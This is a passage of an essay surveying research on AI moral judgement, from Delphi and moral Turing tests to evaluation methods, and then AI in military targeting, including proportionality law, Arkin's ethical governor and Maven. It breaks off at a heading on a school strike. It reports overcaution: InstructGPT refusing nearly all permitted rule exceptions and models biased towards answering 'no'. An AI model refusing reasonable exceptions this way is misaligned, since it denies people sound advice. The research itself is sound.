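In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI, a research organisation in Seattle, put a program called Delphi online. It gave a short moral verdict, such as "it's rude", on any situation a visitor typed in. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) introduced the program, and *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) gave a fuller account.

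The researchers started with a language model that already had some common-sense knowledge, such as that touching a live wire is dangerous. They then trained it on 1.7 million examples of people's verdicts on everyday situations. Like Guarini, who had trained a much smaller network on students' verdicts, they gave it no moral principles. The verdicts came from crowdworkers, people paid to do small online tasks, most of whom were educated white Americans.

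Delphi's verdicts often change sensibly with the context. It labels killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

On examples left out of its training, Delphi matched the crowdworkers' verdicts 92.8 per cent of the time, while GPT-4, a general model from 2023, matched them 79.5 per cent of the time. This comparison favours Delphi because the test examples came from the same collections as its training examples. An older model, GPT-3, improved from 60.2 to 82.8 per cent when its prompt included a few examples with their verdicts. So few examples can't have taught it much about right and wrong, so they probably helped by showing it how these crowdworkers label things.

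Delphi was also right 86.9 per cent of the time when trained on only about 1,700 examples, a thousandth of the full training data. Most everyday verdicts seem to follow patterns that are easy to learn for a program that already contains a lot of general knowledge about the world.

Visitors to the website soon found bad verdicts. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children as okay, but spending $15 billion as wasteful. Visitors also got racist and sexist answers, and the institute added a disclaimer within days.

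Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi for prejudice by combining 38 human rights with 213 groups of people, in statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3 per cent of the statements overall, but with about 6 per cent of those about groups defined by wealth or class. When the researchers wrote "should have the right" instead, the overall rate of disagreement fell to 0.2 per cent. Delphi may have treated some of the original statements as descriptions of the world, in which many poor people can't exercise their rights. It also made some errors about other cultures, such as labelling eating with the left hand in India as normal, although many people there consider it unclean.

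Other critics questioned whether the data were about morality. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) points out that Delphi's verdict on drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "It's bad", which sounds like medical advice. Jiang and colleagues reply that psychologists have found no clear boundary between moral norms and other social norms. But people often distinguish the two, and a program that cannot do this misses part of what it is supposed to predict.

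### Delphi's implicit moral theory

Delphi might have acquired a moral theory from its training examples, though nobody gave it one. In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) looked for such a theory using questionnaires that psychologists had designed for people. Because Delphi was sensitive to wording, the researchers rephrased most questions in several ways and averaged the results.

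Delphi's answers gave most weight to individual freedom, preventing harm and fairness, and less to loyalty, authority and purity. On a questionnaire about utilitarianism, its answers agreed with every statement that everyone's welfare matters equally, but with none that it can be right to harm someone for the greater good. Fraser and colleagues note that this pattern resembles the morality of young, liberal, highly educated Westerners, who probably supplied most of the verdicts Delphi was trained on.

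They then used this profile to predict Delphi's verdicts on specific cases, and several predictions failed. Since Delphi had rejected harming people for the greater good, they expected it to reject diverting a runaway trolley from five workers towards one. Its verdict was "It's ok", although it rejected pushing a man off a bridge to stop the trolley. (People are also less willing to push the man than to pull the switch, so Delphi may just have learned people's verdicts better than it learned any moral theory.) They also expected Delphi to tolerate acts that are disgusting but hurt nobody, such as eating the family dog after a car has killed it, because people who care mainly about harm and freedom tend to tolerate them. Delphi judged all five such acts wrong.

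Some of Delphi's answers are harder to excuse. It fully accepted that an action can never be wrong if it accords with the scriptures, but mostly rejected the same claim about religious traditions. It also labelled 11 of 16 merely odd acts wrong, including putting ketchup on a Caesar salad. A group of 330 people had rated such acts 0.2 on average on a wrongness scale from 0 to 4.

A questionnaire could thus detect moral leanings in Delphi, but they didn't form a set of principles from which anyone could derive its verdicts. The same is true of most people. Fraser and colleagues think we should expect more consistency from a program than from a person, because many people may rely on its verdicts, as they do on a policy.

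A high score on familiar kinds of case may also be weak evidence of how a model will do on unfamiliar ones. In *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) give the examples of throwing a child out of his own birthday party and hiding from one's mother that one smokes cannabis. Their data puts both under the heading of authority, though the descriptions share almost no words. They trained a small language model to sort situations under such headings. Its accuracy on new situations hardly improved as training examples were added, even up to 210,000, whereas its accuracy at telling favourable sentences from unfavourable ones kept improving.

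Liu and colleagues conclude that training helps a model with a new moral case mainly when the training data included a similar one. That would explain why Delphi did so well on test examples from its own collections. But they used small models, and the training data of much larger models includes similar examples for a far wider range of cases.

### When may someone jump the queue?

Most people know the rule against jumping a queue, but also that a cleaner may skip the queue for a toilet in order to clean it. In *When to Make Exceptions*, Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022) tested whether language models could predict such exceptions. They used 148 short cases about three rules: don't jump the queue, don't interfere with other people's property, and don't "cannonball" (jump in curled up) into the pool at a summer camp. They invented the last rule, so no model could have learned its exceptions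 from existing text.

| Case | People who would allow it |
|---|---|
| A traveller whose flight leaves in three hours goes to the front of the queue | 5% |
| A diabetic customer who urgently needs sugar orders without waiting | 88% |
| Hank breaks all his neighbour's windows because a stranger offers him $100 | 3% |
| Hank paints over a mural by his neighbour's daughter because a stranger will otherwise kill his son | 87% |
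| A small child makes a quiet cannonball with a big splash, where the rule is there to keep artwork dry | 32% |
| A child cannonballs to escape a bee, where the rule is there to prevent noise | 70% |

The researchers systematically varied who would gain, who would lose, and whether the act defeated the purpose of the rule. This makes the design a good test of whether a program responds to the considerations that influence people's judgements. It also tests a simple form of the holism of reasons, since a big splash matters if the rule is meant to protect artwork but not if it is meant to prevent noise.

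The majority allowed an exception in 58 of the 148 cases, so a program that always answered "no" would be right 61 per cent of the time. Delphi also scored 61 per cent. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained with human feedback, scored 64 per cent, and nearly all its mistakes were refusals to allow an exception. In 79 per cent of its explanations it quoted the rule without mentioning the special circumstances. In one case it would have banned cannonballs to protect an art class even though there was no class that day.

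Jin and colleagues then had InstructGPT answer a series of questions before giving its verdict, including what the rule was for and who would be better or worse off. Accuracy rose only to 66 per cent, but the model now allowed many more exceptions. Its F1 score, which is lower when a program neglects the rarer answer, rose from 54 to 64 out of 100, compared with 46 for always answering "no". InstructGPT still had the most trouble with the purpose of a rule. When asked whether an act went against that purpose, it was right 40 per cent of the time, hardly better than the 37 per cent for random guessing.

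These scores are from 2022 and are not a reliable guide to current models. Many newer models work through a problem in steps without a special prompt, whereas Jin and colleagues had to prompt InstructGPT to do so. The published cases may also be in newer models' training data, so a fair test would need new rules.

The scoring also hides disagreement among people. A program that would forbid the child to escape the bee by cannonballing is marked wrong, although three in ten people agree with it. As with ratings of paintings, disagreement sets a noise ceiling, a limit on how many individual verdicts any single answer can match.

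### Blind comparisons

In 2000 the philosopher Colin Allen and colleagues proposed a moral version of Turing's test, which a machine passes if judges can't tell its answers to moral questions from a person's. They saw that a machine might fail by giving noticeably better answers, so they also proposed a comparative version, in which the judges say whose answers are more moral.

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, tried both versions on 286 American adults. Each participant read ten pairs of short passages explaining why some act was or wasn't wrong. In each pair, a philosophy student had written one passage and GPT-4 the other. The researchers had picked the best student passages from a class of 68, but used GPT-4's first answer every time.

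Participants first compared the passages without knowing that a machine had written any of them, and only seven guessed that one had. They judged GPT-4's passages more intelligent, rational, trustworthy, fair and virtuous than the student's, but not more or less compassionate. The preference was moderate. When participants said which passage they agreed with more, they chose GPT-4's, on average, in about two more pairs out of ten than the student's.

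The researchers then revealed that a computer had written one passage in each pair and asked participants to identify it. About 80 per cent of participants were right more than half the time, so GPT-4 failed the original version of the test, though it had passed the comparative one. Many participants said they had relied on word choice and length. GPT-4's passages averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the students' passages.

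This experiment is better evidence about explanations than about verdicts. Almost everybody condemns several of the acts, such as robbing someone at gunpoint. A student wrote that the robber had "hurt an innocent man", while GPT-4 mentioned the victim's "right to safety and personal autonomy". Both passages reach the same verdict, and a reader who prefers the second may only be responding to its more polished language. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the whole result to style.

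Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, compared advice from GPT-4o, a model from 2024, with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' moral questions in the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports that 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They found GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.

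The choice of raters may matter. Terwiesch and Meincke (2023), in *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?*, had earlier asked people recruited online, business students, and a panel of experts to compare Appiah's advice with GPT-4's. When they had to choose, the online group slightly preferred GPT-4's advice, while the students and experts had no significant preference. A similar pilot study in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as a writing example to reduce the effect of style.

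### Preferred advice and correct advice

Suppose a man asks whether to tell his sister that her fiancé has a secret gambling debt, and gets two replies. The first advises him to say nothing, in three warm paragraphs that acknowledge everyone's feelings. The second is "Tell her before the wedding, because she is about to share the debt." If he ought to tell her, the first reply is bad advice, but many readers might still rate it more thoughtful and compassionate.

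Asking readers directly which advice is correct doesn't solve the problem, because they can only answer from their own moral views. *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* (2025) found that people's opinions of an AI's verdicts depended partly on whether the verdicts matched what they already believed. If readers share a prejudice, they will favour advice that reflects it. For example, most people in a slave-owning town in 1850 would probably have preferred advice to hand over a runaway.

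Patients can also prefer a bad doctor's advice, but in medicine we can check whether they recover. No similar check can show whether Appiah or GPT-4o gave the right advice, and neither one's advice can be used as the standard for judging the other's.

The ratings are still good evidence that people accept a machine's moral advice, and the expert panel is some evidence that competent judges do. Anyone who argues that no machine could produce such advice has to explain why readers who didn't know the source didn't find it worse than a professional's.

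### Changing the wording

We can sometimes tell that a program has made a mistake without knowing the correct verdict. If it gives opposite verdicts on the same case, at least one of them is wrong.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that merely relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' verdicts. They argue that earlier conclusions about these models' moral preferences therefore don't hold up, because the experiments partly measured preferences for labels and positions.

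In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 22 realistic dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to several models, including versions of GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3. Where self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models gave more altruistic answers than the people did. But in moral dilemmas, their answers showed a stronger omission bias, a tendency to favour doing nothing over acting.

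A second experiment found that most of the models, unlike people, were biased towards answering "no", however the researchers phrased the question. Such a model might answer "no" when asked whether Maria should stop for the stranger and "no" again when asked whether she should drive on, and so advise her against both options.

Cheung and colleagues also compared models before and after the extra training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training probably caused the biases. GPT-4o didn't show the bias towards "no", so that bias isn't inevitable in language models. People are also inconsistent, and Cheung and colleagues found omission bias in both people and models. But if the phrasing of a question leads to bad advice, a popular model may give that advice to millions of people rather than to one friend.

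Some changes of detail should make no moral difference. In *Bias in Decision-Making for AI's Ethical Dilemmas*, Xu, Zhu and Yan ran 50,400 trials with nine models, using four dilemmas and varying the protected characteristics of the people in them, such as race or gender. All nine models showed significant biases, though not always in the same direction. Some changes of verdict may be reasonable, such as saving a child before an adult, but it is very hard to think of a good reason for saving someone because of their race.

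Testing whether a program's verdicts change with the wording of a question or the race of the people involved can reveal bad judgement. Passing doesn't establish good judgement, because a program that answered "it is wrong" to everything would also pass.

### Picking out what matters

An account of Maria's morning that mentions only a promise, a brother, a stranger and an empty road has already had the irrelevant details removed. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested the moral abilities of language models, and found that nearly all used cases simplified in this way. They compare this to "doing 99% of the work on behalf of the model" and then testing it on the rest. Only one paper made a program extract the morally relevant details from a raw stream of information.

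In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Lazar and colleagues (2025) tried to measure moral sensitivity, the ability to notice which features of a case matter morally. They compared language models with members of the public and professional philosophers, first on ordinary test cases and then on new ones that buried the relevant features among irrelevant details. The models generally did better than the public on the ordinary cases, but several did significantly worse on the new ones. A high score on the ordinary cases therefore didn't guarantee that a model would notice the relevant features when they were harder to find.

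*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026), from the Australian National University, reports better results for eight newer models. The researchers asked each model to list the morally relevant features of a case, then added irrelevant information and asked again. They compared the two lists using a program that converts texts into strings of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings. The added information often changed how many features a model listed, but the content of the lists stayed similar for every kind of distraction.

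This method needs no answer key, so it is easy to apply to thousands of cases. The researchers only need to know which details they added, and those details must be irrelevant. But the method measures whether a model's verdict stays the same when the details are added, so a model that overlooked the stranger in both versions of Maria's morning would do well. The two studies also used different measures, so we can't tell how much of the improvement is due to better models.

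Both bear on the claim by Jaeger and colleagues that no algorithm can pick out what is relevant unless somebody has already defined the possibilities. The models in the 2026 study had no list of relevant features to choose from, but the question told them to look for moral features. A person usually has to notice a moral problem without a prompt. Snoswell and colleagues recommend testing this too, by giving models long records of events and checking whether they detect that something in them matters morally.

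### What counts as a right answer?

Most researchers have scored models by comparing their verdicts with reference answers. In their survey, Snoswell and colleagues counted the papers that used each of several methods, and a paper could use more than one.

| Method of assessment | Papers, out of 69 |
|---|---|
| Compare verdicts with reference answers | 52 |
| Check consistency across similar cases or repeated questions | 28 |
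| Assess the quality of the reasoning | 27 |
| Check whether verdicts are within reasonable bounds | 10 |
| Use some form of moral Turing test | 7 |

Reference answers are often the majority verdict of crowdworkers. Snoswell and colleagues object that reasonable people disagree about most complicated moral problems, and that combining their verdicts can produce nonsense. For example, suppose three people agree that Maria must drive on if her promise was serious and the stranger is safe, and that otherwise she may stop, but they disagree about whether those two conditions hold.

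| | Was the promise serious? | Is the stranger safe? | Must she drive on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Cora | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each person is consistent, but the majority's answers contradict the principle that all three accept. A program that matched the majority on every question would get a perfect score, even though its answers about the case would be inconsistent.

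The majority's verdict can also be coherent and unacceptable. In the Moral Machine experiment, which collected millions of verdicts on whom a self-driving car should spare, most people preferred to save athletes rather than overweight people. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* compares models' preferences with these human ones, including the preference for fitter people. As Fraser and colleagues argue, a car shouldn't act on that preference, so a model may be better for departing from the human average on this point.

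A single reference answer is even more doubtful when the people judging come from different cultures. In *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?*, Kumar and Jurgens (2025) collected responses to the same dilemmas from speakers of Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. Overall, people chose each of the two possible actions about equally often. All six groups valued good character highly, but Arabic and Hindi speakers also particularly emphasised rights, Spanish speakers the good of the majority, and Russian speakers rules. These differences are only rough evidence, because just three people in each language answered each dilemma and a model had written many of the dilemmas in English. Still, they show that a score for "moral accuracy" is incomplete without a statement of whose verdicts the model was matching. Delphi's 92.8 per cent, for example, measures agreement with American crowdworkers.

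Snoswell and colleagues conclude that researchers should mostly stop looking for a moral ground truth, except in extreme cases. Even where a correct verdict exists, test designers can't assume they know it. Snoswell and colleagues propose asking instead whether a model is reasonable, meaning that it keeps its verdicts within an acceptable range, gives adequate reasons for them, treats similar cases alike, and makes only understandable mistakes.

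Somebody still has to decide which verdicts are acceptable and which cases are alike. This is easier than writing an answer key, because people who disagree about the best verdict often agree on which verdicts are terrible. Ann and Ben disagree about whether Maria may stop, but both would reject a verdict that she should rob the stranger. The task is harder for abortion, because many people find the opposing verdict itself unacceptable. Early versions of Delphi called abortion murder and a later version called it acceptable, and either verdict would have outraged many Americans.

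In February 2026 Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind made similar proposals in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in *Nature*. They want to know whether a model gives appropriate answers because of the considerations that make them appropriate, or only imitates such answers. They suggest, among other things, testing models on cases that superficially resemble familiar ones. For example, a man donates sperm to his son so that the son and his partner can have a child. A good answer might discuss what it would mean for the child to have a grandfather who is also its biological father. A model that objected to incest would have been misled by the resemblance, since nobody has sex with a relative.

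Haas and colleagues also suggest that a model might offer a range of acceptable answers, or adapt its answer to the moral code of the person asking. This works well for a diner deciding whether to order pork, since the answer may depend on whether she is Jewish, Muslim or vegetarian, but less well for someone unsure whether her own community is right about abortion. She already knows what the people around her think, so even a perfect prediction of their verdict would not answer her question.

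## Judgement in war: the law's standard and the systems built to meet it

Soldiers must decide whom and what they may attack, and armies now use software to help them. Unlike Maria's choice between her brother and the stranger, these decisions have a written legal standard. Part of it concerns facts that a machine can estimate, such as how many people sleep in a building. The rest requires somebody to compare civilian lives with military gains.

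### What the law requires

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified it, but accepts its basic rules on distinction and proportionality as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

Article 48 sets out the rule of distinction, which requires armed forces always to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones, and to attack only combatants and military objects. Article 51 adds that civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. A baker may be attacked while he fires a mortar at a convoy, but not for selling bread to the mortar crew. In case of doubt, attackers must presume that a person is a civilian and that a school is not in military use.

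Article 51 also contains the rule of proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to "the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". This limit applies even when the target is lawful, according to the casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Under the precautions in Article 57, people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm. They must call the attack off if it becomes clear that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law states that a disproportionate attack is a war crime under the statute of the International Criminal Court only if the attacker acts intentionally.

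None of these articles defines "excessive". In 2000 a committee advising the prosecutor of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia reviewed NATO's bombing campaign there. It thought a human rights lawyer and an experienced commander would probably weigh the same strike differently, and proposed judging strikes by the values of the "reasonable military commander". It expected such commanders to disagree in close cases but to agree in many others that the harm was clearly disproportionate. Three years later the tribunal itself asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected. Under that test, a commander who had good reason to expect an empty street does not break the rule merely because a bus turns into it.

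Two reasonable commanders can give opposite orders, so the law's standard is closer to a test of whether competent judges would accept a verdict than a test of whether it is the only correct one.

### One strike, in numbers

Suppose a commander wants to destroy a rocket store that stands between a block of flats and a workshop. The flats hold 40 people at night and 12 by day. The workshop has ten workers by day and is empty at night. A large bomb has a 95 per cent chance of destroying the store, a 20 per cent chance of killing each person in the flats and a 50 per cent chance of killing each person in the workshop. For a small bomb, the chances are 80, 5 and 20 per cent.

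| Plan | Chance of destroying the store | Expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Large bomb, day | 95% | 12 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.5 = 7.4 |
| Large bomb, night | 95% | 40 × 0.2 = 8.0 |
| Small bomb, day | 80% | 12 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.2 = 2.6 |
| Small bomb, night | 80% | 40 × 0.05 = 2.0 |

A program with good data could fill in this table faster than any officer, and probably more accurately. It could also reject two of the plans without making any moral judgement, because the large bomb kills more people at night than by day, and the small bomb kills more by day than at night, with the same chance of success either way.

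The remaining options are the large bomb by day, the small bomb at night, and no attack. A program might also estimate the military advantage, for example that losing the store would delay the enemy's offensive by three days. But the table gives no way to weigh days of delay against deaths, so the commander still has to decide whether two expected deaths are excessive for an 80 per cent chance of a three-day delay.

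Let *k* be the largest number of expected civilian deaths that the certain destruction of the store would justify, and suppose that a smaller chance of success justifies proportionately fewer. Then the small bomb at night is proportionate if 2.0 ≤ 0.8*k*, or *k* is at least 2.5. The large bomb by day is proportionate if 7.4 ≤ 0.95*k*, or *k* is at least about 7.8. If *k* is 2, the commander may use neither bomb. If *k* is 5, she may use only the small one.

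If *k* is 10, both plans pass, but the large bomb is still hard to defend. It raises the chance of success by 15 percentage points and kills 5.4 more people on average, which works out to 36 deaths per additional success. Article 57 would also give her a reason to choose the small bomb.

Once somebody supplies *k*, the rest is simple arithmetic. The law provides neither *k* nor this formula, which is only the simplest one that could work. No sensor can measure *k*, and it changes as the war proceeds. A three-day delay may be worth a great deal if reinforcements arrive tomorrow and nothing if a ceasefire begins tonight.

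The figures in the table also depend on the building being a rocket store. Suppose there is one chance in ten that the enemy has moved the rockets out and families have moved in, and that even the small bomb would then kill 30 of them. The expected deaths at night rise from 2 to 5, and the chance of destroying the rockets falls from 80 to 72 per cent. A program can do this sum too, but the law doesn't let the commander rely on the new figures if she could send a drone to look.

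Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, argue against setting a single threshold of certainty for attacks. That seems right, because being 90 per cent sure may be enough for a soldier returning fire at a gunman, but not for a pilot who could wait a day before attacking a building.

### How far experts disagree

People often compare unlike things, as governments do when they decide how much to spend on a safer road, so it might be possible to find *k* by asking experienced people. *Unreliable Protection* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues, 2020) tested this experimentally, using dilemmas about how many civilians an attacker may kill as a side effect of hitting a lawful target. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, the researchers surveyed 289 academic experts in law and in the ethics of war, from 11 countries, and 234 military officers. They also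 surveyed laypeople.

Statman and colleagues assessed whether people's verdicts converged, whether the verdicts responded to relevant factors, and whether people could resist biases. The academics and officers did well on relevant factors, unlike the laypeople, but neither group of experts reached a reasonable degree of convergence. The researchers concluded that the rule may not protect civilians reliably, even when armies try to follow it.

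Experts can respond to the right things and still disagree. Three officers might each accept twice as many civilian deaths for a headquarters as for a rocket store. One sets the limits at 4 deaths for the headquarters and 2 for the rocket store, another at 10 and 5, and the last at 20 and 10. All three respond to the importance of the target in the same proportion, but they would give different orders about the rocket store.

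As with the two critics and the barn painting, the officers' disagreement doesn't make proportionality uncomputable, but someone has to choose whose verdicts count before there is a single function to compute. Averaging the officers' limits for the rocket store would give about 5.7, which none of them chose.

The disagreement is as much a problem for people as for machines. If experts' limits vary this widely, whether a family survives may depend on which officer is on duty. A machine would apply the same limit every time, but it would also repeat a bad limit in every strike, whereas the errors of many officers might partly cancel out.

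An earlier study, *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, asked 331 lawyers and legal academics about targeted killings of suspected terrorists. Their verdicts also responded to relevant facts, but correlated with their ideological preferences. This suggests that some of the disagreement comes from values that more legal training wouldn't remove.

*In Bello Proportionality*, by three of the researchers behind the 2020 experiment, argues that the disagreement casts serious doubt on whether experts can give practical guidance. It suggests approaching proportionality through virtue ethics instead. A commander of good character would presumably take more care over the decision, but she would still have to decide whether to accept the two expected deaths, and another good commander might choose differently.

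The experiment doesn't refute the committee's belief that many cases are clear. Nearly everyone would refuse to destroy a full hospital to kill one sentry. A cautious designer could therefore have a program refuse any attack above the highest limit that reasonable commanders defend, and refer any attack between their lowest and highest limits to a person, though someone would still have to decide which commanders are reasonable.

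### Collateral damage estimates

The US military already separates the calculation from the weighing. Its planners use a procedure called collateral damage estimation, which a 2009 Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction set out as a series of questions.

1. Can the planner positively identify the target?
2. Are there civilians or protected buildings within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Would another weapon or method reduce the harm and still accomplish the mission?
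4. If not, how many civilians will the attack probably kill or injure?
5. Is that excessive in relation to the expected advantage, and should a more senior commander decide?

Analysts rely largely on tables and software to answer the middle questions. An analyst draws a circle around the aim point, with a radius that depends on the weapon. If the circle contains nothing civilian, the estimate can stop there. Otherwise the analyst tries smaller weapons, different fuses and different angles of attack. If some risk remains, she estimates casualties from the floor area affected, the number of people usually there at that time of day, and the proportion likely to be killed or injured. If the strike affects 1,000 square metres, with two people per 100 square metres and a casualty rate of 25 per cent, the estimate is five casualties.

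The method doesn't count unknown passers-by, such as people driving along a nearby road. It also doesn't predict secondary explosions, which could be the main danger to people living beside a rocket store.

Commanders have used numerical cut-offs to answer the last question. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, they needed approval from Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, for air strikes likely to kill more than 30 civilians. In July that year, the *New York Times* reported that they had proposed more than 50 such strikes and that he had approved them all. In 2016, US commanders fighting Islamic State could approve some strikes that they expected to kill up to ten civilians.

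Such a cut-off looks like *k*, but it determines who makes the decision, not what the decision should be. With a cut-off of 30, killing 20 civilians to destroy one lorry would still be disproportionate, and a strike expected to kill 40 might be lawful if it prevented a massacre. In practice, though, an officer under pressure might treat an expected death toll below the cut-off as permission.

The estimates also cannot be more accurate than the intelligence behind them. The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited more than 100 sites of air strikes in northern Iraq and reported in 2017 that about one strike in five had killed civilians, over 31 times the rate that the US-led coalition acknowledged. Better calculations would not have protected the families that nobody knew were there.

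### Arkin's ethical governor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin tried to put the whole sequence, including the final permission, inside a weapon. He described his "ethical governor" in 2009 in the book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* and related technical papers. The name comes from the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. One part of the robot proposes an attack, and the governor permits or blocks it.

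1. Convert the sensor data and mission orders into statements, such as "the target is an enemy vehicle" and "the target is inside the permitted zone".
2. Compare these with a list of prohibitions from the law of war and the mission's rules of engagement. Block the attack if it would violate any of them.
3. Check whether at least one obligation in the orders calls for the attack. If none does, block it.
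4. Try different weapons and firing positions, and estimate the damage from each. Discard any that probably wouldn't work, or that would do more civilian harm than the target's military importance allows.
5. If any options remain, permit the least harmful. Otherwise, block the attack.

So the robot does not fire unless it has both permission and a positive reason to shoot. This default is safer than that of Passamonti's drone, which continued its strike if it reached no verdict.

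Arkin and his colleagues tested a prototype of the governor in simulations. They based one on a 2006 episode in Afghanistan in which a US drone's operators saw a large group of Taliban fighters at what seemed to be a funeral and did not attack. The simulated drone found fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because attacks on cemeteries were prohibited. In another simulation, the drone found enemy forces near civilian buildings, and the governor searched for a weapon and firing position that would keep the damage within the permitted limit.

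The simulations showed that the program could apply its rules in the right order. They gave little evidence that a robot could follow the law on a battlefield, because the simulated world supplied facts that a real drone would have to discover, such as which men were fighters and which ground was a cemetery. The proportionality step also needed a limit on civilian harm for each level of military importance. People had to set both in advance, so the governor didn't work out the *k* it applied.

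Arkin also designed a component that would gradually deny the robot the use of its weapons when an attack did more harm than predicted, much as guilt might make a soldier reluctant to shoot. This would limit the damage from a bad estimate, but only if the robot could identify the people it had killed.

A philosopher such as McDowell would expect situations that the list of prohibitions doesn't cover. The roboticist Noel Sharkey has described one from Iraq, in which US marines trapped some insurgents in an alley and then saw that they were carrying a coffin. The marines lowered their weapons, took off their helmets and let the men pass. A programmer could add coffins to the list, but would probably think of it only after hearing the story. But the law didn't require the marines to hold fire, so a governor that shot would not have broken it by doing so.

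### Copying people whom others trust

If experts disagree about *k*, an engineer can choose one expert, or a type of expert, to copy. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, took this approach in a programme called In the Moment, which it announced in 2022. The programme dealt with difficult decisions on which trusted people disagree. Its test case was triage, deciding whom to treat first when there are too many casualties to treat at once.

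Researchers gave experienced people medical scenarios and tried to infer the traits behind their decisions, such as how much risk they accept. They then adjusted a program to match those traits. Finally, other professionals would examine decisions by people and programs without knowing which were which, and choose which decision-makers they would trust to decide for them.

Suppose a gunman and his victim both need surgery, and the gunman is slightly more likely to die without it. A medic who cares only about need will treat the gunman first. Another might give some weight to moral desert, the idea that a person who caused the harm has a weaker claim to treatment, and start with the victim. The program is supposed to decide as the medic whose traits it copies would, not to settle which medic is right.

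In 2024 Brian Hu and colleagues published a data set for this purpose with 62 triage scenarios and six traits, including fairness and moral desert. They instructed language models to decide as someone with a high or low level of a given trait would. They also asked each model several times, sometimes for an answer that fitted the desired trait and sometimes for one that fitted its opposite. If the model chose an option when asked for the opposite, that counted against the option. This made the models' decisions match the intended trait more closely.

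The result shows that instructions can steer a model towards a described set of values. But the test used only 62 written scenarios, so it is little evidence of how the model would perform in a field hospital. The models, including Llama 2, are also long out of date. Triage is in one respect easier than targeting, because a medic mostly weighs lives against other lives, while a commander has to weigh them against rocket stores and days of delay.

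Another DARPA programme, ASIMOV, was for measuring autonomous systems rather than building them. In December 2024 the agency named the contractors that would develop ways of scoring how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how well a machine would perform in it. One contractor, CoVar, planned to represent each scenario and the commander's intentions as a network of labelled facts. A tester could then add a school or remove an escape route and see whether the machine's behaviour changed as it should.

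Changing one detail at a time is a good way to find errors, as the experiments on queues and cannonballs showed. But testers need a correct answer to compare against, and Statman's experts would have given them many different answers for a strike near the limit of proportionality.

### Maven and the war on Iran

The software that the US military relied on most in 2026 was the Maven Smart System, a data platform from Palantir rather than an ethical governor. It succeeded Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to have computers search drone video for objects of interest. The newer system combines satellite images, radar, intelligence reports and other data. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, writes that it can suggest targets and help staff rank ways of hitting them, including the munitions and fuel required. It also uses large language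 models to summarise documents. Work that took hours or days can take minutes.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. According to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and had hit 13,000 within a month. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, gives a later count of 13,500 and reports that Maven supported almost all of the strikes. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites senior officials who said the Pentagon had used Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons.

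A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but many people were at work at once. If 50 teams had reviewed targets around the clock, each would have had 72 minutes per target. The military had also prepared many of the targets long before the war, so we can't infer from the rate of strikes how much thought went into each strike.

Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that armies use such systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. In his view, the systems don't address whether striking more targets leads to victory. This matters legally as well as strategically, because harm to civilians has to be proportionate to an advantage, and a recommendation to bomb a building doesn't establish that destroying it would achieve anything.

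According to Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times cites, Maven recognised objects with roughly 60 per cent accuracy, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Newer versions may be much better. But recognising a lorry is only part of distinction, and even a perfect picture may not show whether the lorry carries rockets or flour.

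### The school at Minab

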